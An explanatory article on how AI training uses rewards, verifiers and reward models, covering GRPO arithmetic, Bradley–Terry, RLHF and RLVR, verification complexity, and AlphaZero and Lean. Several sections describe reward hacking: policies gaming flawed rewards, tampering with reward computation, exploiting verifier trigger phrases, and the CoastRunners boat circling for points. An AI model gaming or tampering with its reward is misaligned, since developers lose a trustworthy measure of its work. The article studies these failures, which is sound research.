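# Automatic verifiers and the limits of reward modelling in AI training

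## Rewards, verifiers and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In chess, a program can compute the reward by applying the rules to the final position. Programs can also check formal proofs or run software against a set of tests. Nobody has a comparable program for a legal memo, a business plan or a letter of condolence. For these tasks, developers usually train a second model to predict how people would rate each attempt, and use its predictions as the reward. The predictions contain errors, so training also reinforces attempts that score well only because the model overrated them.

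Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, have studied this substitution since before chatbots were widely used.

### The training loop

Researchers call the system under training the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each output or action available in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, starts with the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the possible actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the policy turns the heater on and off roughly at random. After many rounds it turns the heater on when the room is cold, because doing so earned reward.

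A language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, fits the same scheme with some simplifications. The prompt is the situation, the complete answer counts as a single action, and usually one reward arrives at the end. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes one round of training. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each of them. The procedure then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others, with a cap on how much one round can change the policy. The updated policy writes the next batch.

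"Better than expected" needs a baseline, since a score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most early work of this kind, gets its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. Shao and colleagues did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt:

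advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and three answers pass. Each pass earns 1 and each failure 0, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. When k of G answers pass, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √15/8, about 0.484. Each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failing answer gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right number is reinforced at +1.29, just as the correct steps are.

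If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation also scales the update, which is therefore zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split. By their formula, a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time yields eight failures in about two out of three groups of eight. Across a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44%. One popular variant, DAPO, discards such groups and samples more; another, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Even a perfectly accurate reward is useless for training if the policy never earns it. Verma's first serious run earned a reward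 of exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not solve any of the problems.

### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier is a program that determines whether an attempt succeeded, without human judgement at the time. The rules of a game are the oldest example. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. With an answer key, the program compares the model's final answer to each problem with the correct one. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A simulator computes the result of an action. For example, in the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, which Lambert also describes, the reward is 1 for every time step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track.

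Game rules and proof checkers are exact verifiers because their results determine whether the stated task was done. In chess, for example, checkmate is a win regardless of how anyone judges the play. Other verifiers only provide evidence about the result we want. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers, and a policy that balances a simulated pole may drop a real one if the simulated physics is inaccurate. A program that uses an answer key can also fail before it compares answers, because it first has to find the answer in free text. Verma gives the example of a solution that ends "so the total is 42 dollars". If the program fails to extract the 42, it marks a correct answer wrong with no visible sign of a fault.

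A verifier can reward a wrong output (a false positive) or fail to reward a right one (a false negative). Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, but the verifier passes one of them. The group should have taught the policy nothing, but the mean reward is now 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.331, and the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, twice what a correct answer got in the earlier example. If instead one of the eight is right and the verifier misses it, all eight get no reward, and the policy learns nothing from the only correct answer. On easier problems, where other answers pass, a false negative trains the policy away from a correct answer.

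The word "verifier" has an older sense that can confuse readers. Lambert points out that the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, used the word for a language model trained to predict whether a solution was correct. A model trained this way is a type of reward model.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model is a learned model that predicts how people would rate an output. People are bad at scoring answers consistently but much better at saying which of two they prefer, so the training data are usually pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on answers from several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that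 it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

To learn from such choices, developers take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores of two answers A and B into a probability that a person prefers A:

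P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer −0.3. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%, that a person will prefer the Ramaphosa answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Here the person chose the Ramaphosa answer, so this penalty is 0.20 and training widens the gap a little. If the person had chosen the Zuma answer, the penalty would have been 1.70, and training would have pushed the scores in the other direction more than four times as strongly. Repeating this over tens of thousands of pairs produces a function that can score answers no person has looked at.

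The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons of this kind can therefore never determine an absolute level of quality. A score of 1.2 means that people would probably prefer the answer to one that scores lower, but the answer may still be bad.

The data on the South African pair also leave out why one answer was preferred. That answer was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious. A reward model that rewarded caution would fit this pair as well as one that rewarded correctness. More pairs help to separate correctness from the other traits if they include short correct answers and long false ones, and if the people choosing can tell which answers are correct.

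### RLHF and RLVR

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model of this kind. Developers usually first train a language model to follow instructions by imitating good answers, then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them, and finally run reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores as the reward. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fit the reward model to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and used about 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. It trained ChatGPT using the same methods, with slight changes.

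Reinforcement learning from human feedback is older than its name. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots is the usual starting point, called the method preference-based reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the current name to papers by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. By April 2022 the name appeared in the title of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the method to a general assistant.

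RLHF does not maximise the reward model's score alone. The objective subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × (distance between the policy and the model it started from)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have shifted, and β sets how heavily a shift is penalised. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that a policy trained without it may drift into answers that exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model. Adding the penalty in effect treats the reward as trustworthy only near the kind of text that people judged.

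Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), their report on an openly documented language model, though others had already trained models on checked mathematics answers. They gave a reward of 10 for answers the verifier judged correct and 0 for all others. About half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with an answer key, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a short program can check. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise distinguishes automatically checkable signals from models of human preference.

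The gains in *Tulu 3* were modest. The version with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, while the version with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. On GSM8K, the checker alone worked better than the checker combined with a reward model's score. This is some evidence that a learned score adds mostly noise when a program can already check the answer, though it is not evidence about tasks that no program can check. An arithmetic checker also doesn't measure a model's other skills, and the policy's average over a broad set of tests usually fell when the team loosened the penalty for moving away from its starting point.

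Developers now use both methods on the same model. In Lambert's account, updated in November 2026, preference training shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLVR improves performance in domains where a program can check the result. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, which has the best-documented early recipe for large-scale RLVR, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. This division depends on which tasks have verifiers and does not imply that the others matter less.

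### Tasks that come without a score

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described the underlying problem in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, when reinforcement learning was still mostly used for games. Atari games come with a score, and Go and StarCraft II have a clear winner, but answering emails or running a business has neither. The objective of such a task, they wrote, is "only indirectly available through the intentions of the human user", and often the user could not state it fully if asked. They called the problem of producing behaviour that fits those intentions the agent alignment problem.

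The proposal was to have a reward model learn what to achieve from the user's feedback, and a policy learn how to achieve it by reinforcement learning against that model. The user then has to judge only results, and only some of them, which matters because reinforcement learning may need far more attempts than any person could review. Developers can also check separately whether the reward model captures the user's intention and whether the policy follows the reward model. The plan assumes that a model can learn intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

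Leike and colleagues also offered a short argument that the aim is at least coherent. If the user would accept any course of behaviour at all, then a suitable reward function exists, namely one that gives a reward for every course of behaviour the user would accept and none for any other. The argument is sound, but as they acknowledged, it doesn't establish the harder claim that a model of realistic size can represent this function, or learn it from a practical amount of feedback and apply it correctly to behaviour that no user has seen.

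Leike and colleagues worried most about reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward through a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. They distinguished two forms. In reward gaming, the reward is computed as designed, but the design rewards something undesirable. Their example comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. In reward tampering, the policy interferes with the computation. It might alter the feedback, the observations that the reward model receives, the code, or the memory location that stores the reward. Super Mario World contains a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code, so a policy could in principle write itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues thought such cases somewhat contrived at the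 time.

Preventing tampering requires secure software, while preventing gaming requires a better reward. They thought the greatest weakness of the approach was possibly the uncertainty over whether anyone can supply such a reward in practice. Part of the difficulty is that a loophole and a brilliant idea can look alike. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which no human would have recommended, and it turned the game. A reward that punished everything strange would have punished that move too. Fresh feedback helps because people can mark down exploits, but only the ones they notice. Bai and colleagues retrained their preference models about once a week.

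Verifier programs can be gamed too. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's accuracy, measured by exact match, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma could see the fall because the right answers were available. The collapse in the Atari experiment was also visible only because the game's own score could be compared with the learned one. When developers learn a reward because they cannot compute it, as with a legal memo, they have no such second score, and the people who might supply one are the people whose judgements the reward model already imitates.

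## Theory: when checking is easier than doing

The plan of Leike and colleagues depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Judging may take less labour or fewer insights. A sudoku, an example used in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a filled grid quickly. If the assumption holds, a user can train a policy to do things the user cannot. Where it fails, the reward comes from someone who cannot reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one.

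Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption that checking is easier than doing fails for yes-or-no questions. Giving one of two possible answers is trivial, but judging it means answering the question. If a policy replies "yes" when asked whether a bridge will hold, a user who wants to reward it correctly has to work out whether it will. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

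### Support from complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how fast a computer's work grows with the size of a problem. Leike and colleagues use an example from this field, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip along the roads on a map that visits every town exactly once. Thirty towns allow about 4 × 10³⁰ different round trips. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but nobody knows one that stays fast on every large map. Checking a proposed trip takes thirty look-ups, one for each road, and a scan of the list of towns for repeats.

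A problem belongs to the class P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if some program can check a proposed solution that quickly. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is among the hardest in NP, since a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other NP problem. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Leike and colleagues count this belief as support for their assumption. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) notes that nobody has proved that P and NP differ, although the question dates from 1971.

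Two related questions were settled in 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Aaronson mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). Roughly, this hypothesis held that one standard NP problem takes exponential time in the worst case. P ≠ NP could still be true, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. However, the refutation makes the remark by Leike and colleagues that finding a cycle can take exponential time with known algorithms out of date, since it described the algorithms of 2018.

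We would learn little about grading emails even from a proof that P ≠ NP, because the proof would concern the worst cases of precisely defined problems as their inputs grow without limit. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates this formal question from the everyday idea that whatever we can check efficiently we can also compute efficiently. It argues that AI has already brought most of the practical benefits of P = NP, whether or not P equals NP.

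### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the analogy assumes the point in dispute. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that P ≠ NP therefore implies only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. This is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but no program can check, for every program it might receive, whether that program halts.

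Several commenters replied that the example switches tasks. Whoever writes the one-line program can also show why it halts. The impossible task is to judge whether an arbitrary program halts, but a customer who asked for a program that halts can reject any that are baffling. One commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

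Another commenter pointed out that in complexity theory, checking a solution means checking a proof of it. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and hands over only the product. The recipient would generally have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the two primes are included, the recipient can check this quickly. Another comment argued that if we can choose any valid form of proof, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can always rerun the solver's method. That is true, but it doesn't help a person grading the work of a more capable system, because that person doesn't have the system's method.

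The objection is stronger when someone is trying to fool the checker, or when the verdict has to hold for every input. One participant argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. Similarly, writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure, since one hidden flaw makes it insecure. The reply was that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Finding a flaw may be hard, but confirming one that somebody points out is usually easy, so AI systems could do the searching. Someone else objected that a search that keeps finding flaws never shows that none are left.

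Complexity theory contains the same asymmetry. One can prove that a map has a round trip by showing the trip, but there is no known type of proof that is short for every map without one. Claims that a program has no security hole, or that a plan contains no hidden message, are likewise claims that something is absent. Asking for explanations, as Leike and colleagues suggest, therefore helps more when the claim is that something is present.

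Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it puts the reward under something close to adversarial pressure, even though nobody intends it. A flaw in the reward that human writing would almost never expose still matters if the policy can produce outputs that exploit it. Wentworth later traced much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, whose 2017 work helped start RLHF, to the question of how easy checking is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if checking is generally easy, delegation is viable in some deep, general sense.

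### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a reward would be safe however hard a policy optimises it. They compare a proxy, which is the reward that training uses, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. A policy's value under either one is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies A and B such that

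value of A < value of B under the proxy, and value of A > value of B under the true reward.

Moving from A to B then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. This happens in two uninteresting ways. The rewards may be equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order, or one may be trivial, giving every policy the same value.

Their main theorem shows that, for most sets of policies, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It requires the set to contain an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies that choose actions by looking only at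 the current state qualifies. So does the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so considering only policies that already do well doesn't avoid the result.

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. We multiply each of these frequencies by the reward for that action in that state and add up the results. Suppose the policy's values under the proxy and true rewards rise fastest in different directions. If the policy has room to change in every direction, some small change will raise one value and lower the other.

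Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks two fixed lists of rooms in the opposite order to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. The two-room proxy becomes hackable too if the robot can randomise. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, has a true value of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic, six times in ten, has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.6. By switching from the first policy to the second, the robot gains proxy reward while losing more than half of the true value.

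Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. They required only that two policies in the set differ in their visit frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the frequencies not all lie on one line, because on a line any second non-trivial reward either keeps the whole order of the policies or reverses it. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and there is no particular reason to expect a reward model fitted to human choices to be that proxy.

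Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommended using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also called their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward. The rewards would count as hackable, though this outcome poses little danger. The theorem also assumes that policies can vary in every direction, which is impossible for a neural network with fewer parameters than the policy space has dimensions. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets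 without this freedom, one that allows an unhackable proxy and one that does not.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. A flawed proxy is therefore acceptable as long as training on it improves on the base policy.

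### Random errors in a verifier

A set of unit tests is a proxy too, so the theorem applies to approximate verifiers as well as to reward models. It takes no account of how often the errors occur. To bring that in, let r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the probability that it refuses a right one. Suppose for now that these probabilities depend on nothing else about the answer. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

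expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r* = ρ⁺ + J · r*

The chance of reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer (r* = 0) and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one (r* = 1). The difference, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is known as Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that training with a group baseline removes the constant term ρ⁺. On average, this term adds the same amount to every answer's reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. This leaves the true reward scaled by J, and dividing by the standard deviation then rescales it again.

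A verifier with a 2% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate has a J of 0.88. If half of 1,000 attempts are right, it rewards 450 of the 500 right answers and 10 of the 500 wrong ones, so about 98% of the rewarded answers are right. On a harder problem, where only 10 of the 1,000 attempts are right, it rewards 9 of those and about 20 of the 990 wrong ones. Only about 31% of the rewarded answers are then right, although the verifier and its J are the same.

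Training can still make progress on the harder problem, because a right answer earns reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time. If the verifier's errors are random, every mistake has the same 2% chance of reward each time the policy makes it, even if it was rewarded before, so the average update favours right answers. It takes many groups of attempts for this average to show, because in groups of eight, about 15% contain a rewarded wrong answer and only about 7% contain a rewarded right one.

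Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. They consider one prompt and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. For small steps and average behaviour, GRPO changes p at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Every factor except J is positive whenever the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, the verifier rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and training destroys whatever ability the policy had. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", because random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. They estimate that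 with a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

Applying the equation to the example shows that difficulty matters as well as J, because the same error rates slow training much more on the problems that are hardest for the policy. When half of the attempts are right, σ is about 0.50, and training runs at 88% of its speed with a perfect verifier. When 1% are right, false positives raise σ from about 0.10 to about 0.17, and training runs at only 52% of its speed with a perfect verifier.

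"Rate, not fate" also assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, p settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. A weaker signal then leaves more errors at the end of training.

An average J can also hide large differences between tasks. J may be well above zero across a collection of coding problems even if the tests for one problem pass the same bug every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that rewards for real bugs were concentrated in a predictable subset of tasks, even though the overall averages looked harmless.

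### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error also depends on the prompt and the output, such as whether the output contains a certain keyword. Random errors keep the same rates throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because the policy can learn to produce or avoid whatever causes them.

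Suppose the verifier in the example still rejects 10% of right answers at random, but passes a wrong answer if and only if it contains a particular stock phrase. Before training, 2% of wrong answers contain the phrase, so an audit would find the same error rates and the same J of 0.88 as before. But a wrong answer with the phrase always earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.90 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. When half of the wrong answers contain it, ρ⁺ is 0.50 and J has fallen to 0.40. Once more than 90% contain it, J is negative and training pushes the policy away from right answers.

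Rad and colleagues note that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment, and that error rates may drift. The equation still holds in this example, but an audit before training could not have predicted the result. Random errors average out because nothing in a wrong answer predicts whether it will pass, so training has no feature to reinforce. The phrase, however, predicts reward perfectly, so more training makes the problem worse.

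How much harm this does depends on the behaviour that comes with the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing the trigger. If it is positive, those outputs tend to be better than the policy's other answers to the same prompts. Rewarding the trigger then mostly wastes the training signal, because eventually nearly every answer earns full reward and there are no differences left to learn from. If it is negative, training reinforces worse-than-average behaviour, and accuracy can collapse. The trigger's initial frequency also matters, because training cannot reinforce a trigger that the policy never produces.

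Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful. If a verifier rejects correct answers in one format, the policy can earn reward by using another. But if it rejects every answer in a subject, no answer there earns reward, and the policy learns nothing about that subject.

Gupta and Joshi report that no theory comparable to the analysis by Rad and colleagues exists yet for errors that a policy can exploit, and they consider this the largest gap in the field. The definition of an error also depends on what the designer considers right, which Gupta and Joshi point out is a choice even in mathematics. If the aim is valid reasoning, a correct number at the end of a faulty argument is a false positive. Competent judges may disagree about whether a letter of condolence is good at all, and in that case r*, the error rates and J have no settled values.

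## Board games and formal mathematics: training against exact verifiers

The rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) are exact verifiers, meaning their error rate is zero. The nearest equivalent outside games is a proof checker for formal mathematics. In both settings, developers have trained systems well beyond the available human examples.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how it started with only the rules of each game. It had no human games to imitate and none of the hand-written evaluation rules that chess programs had relied on for decades.

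A single neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The output p gives a probability for each move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move. Since θ starts out random, both outputs are worthless at first.

AlphaZero chooses each move using a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than just playing the move that p ranks highest. The search runs many short simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that have a high probability under p, and that have led to positions with a high v. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into its estimates for the moves that led there. Most of the simulations end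 up on the moves whose estimates stay high. AlphaZero turns the number of visits to each move into a list of probabilities, π, and picks its move from π.

It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This is the only outside judgement in the whole procedure, because no person or program ever marks a single move as good or bad. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the following loss on positions from the games:

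l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual result, z, and the network's prediction, v. If the network predicted 0.6 for a position and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the player won, it is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

The term −πᵀ log p compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search. Suppose the search gives three possible moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the network gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The term is then 1.14. If the network's probabilities matched those of the search, the term would be 0.80, its lowest possible value here. Training therefore teaches the network to predict without search what the search needed many simulations to compute, and the next search starts from better predictions.

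The last term, c‖θ‖², is a small constant times the sum of the squared parameters. It keeps the parameters from growing large, a common precaution against fitting chance patterns in the data.

The search relies on the network's own outputs, so matching p to π could by itself produce a network whose predictions are only consistent with each other. Training on the result z also ties those predictions to the actual outcomes of games.

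AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, each on 4,096 positions. Training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 16 newer ones to adjust the network, and took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after two. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program.

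### Why the learned value does not drift

AlphaZero's value estimate, v, resembles a reward model because it is a learned prediction that guides the choice of moves. The search favours moves with a high v, so it can select moves that v overrates, just as an RLHF policy can learn to produce outputs that its reward model overrates. When this happens in RLHF, the reward model's scores can keep rising while the quality they are meant to predict does not.

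Suppose the network overrates a certain kind of attack on the king, giving such positions a v of 0.6 although the attacker wins and loses equally often. The search favours moves that lead to these positions, so AlphaZero plays more games that contain them, and those games become training data. The average z in those games is 0, and (z − v)² is smallest on average when v equals the average z, so training lowers v from 0.6 towards 0.

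An RLHF policy also finds outputs that its reward model overrates, but these errors go uncorrected until people judge new samples. In the Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, the frozen reward model received no correction at all. The rules protect AlphaZero because they soon determine the outcome that v predicts. A reward model lacks this check for most outputs because nobody will ever make the human judgement it predicts.

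The rules can correct v only in positions that come up in play. KataGo is a superhuman open-source Go program that also learns by self-play. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group because KataGo misjudges the danger to it. This worked even when KataGo searched with up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

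From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its self-play games from positions based on the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new opponents that beat the retrained networks. One of them won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023. It used a different strategy, which led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones, but this worked less well when KataGo searched longer.

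The verifier correctly scored every lost game among these as a loss. Ordinary self-play had produced too few such positions for the network to learn from. An exact verifier gives the correct reward for every attempt in training, but this does not guarantee good behaviour in situations that training rarely or never produced.

### CoastRunners

A program can also compute a score without error even if the score does not measure what the developers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

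The policy found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, but the policy's average score was 20% higher than human players'. The game score and the intended goal are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because circling earns a higher score than finishing but serves the goal less well.

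DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe if it assigns a number, called a potential, to every situation and rewards only changes in that number. For a race, the potential could be the distance covered along the course. The boat would then gain reward by moving forward and lose the same amount by moving back, so a full circle would give no net reward, ignoring the discounting of later rewards. The targets in CoastRunners gave reward again on every lap, which made circling the best policy.

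A verifier is exact only relative to a stated task. The game's counter is an exact verifier for the task "score as many points as possible", which the policy did well, but it is a poor proxy for the task "win the race". A program that recorded finishing times would have been easy to write, so the problem in this case was the choice of reward rather than the lack of a verifier.

OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations or feedback as possible remedies, and suggested that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Both remedies would use human judgement to correct an exact score, which is the reverse of replacing a reward model with a verifier. OpenAI also warned that a learned reward could itself give high scores to behaviour that matches no reasonable goal.

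### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning software for writing mathematics precisely enough that a program can check it. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof that A implies B is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. A function that swaps the two proofs in a pair therefore proves that "P and Q" implies "Q and P".

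A small program called the kernel checks that the object has the required type. In the example, it confirms that the function accepts a pair of the right kind and returns a proof of Q paired with a proof of P. The kernel applies the same few rules to a proof with millions of parts.

People seldom write these proof objects by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that build pieces of the proof. A tactic can be complicated, badly written or chosen by a neural network without affecting the correctness of accepted proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), the report of a verification project in Lean, explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. A mathematician can therefore accept a very long machine-made proof without reading it, but still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and trust the kernel.

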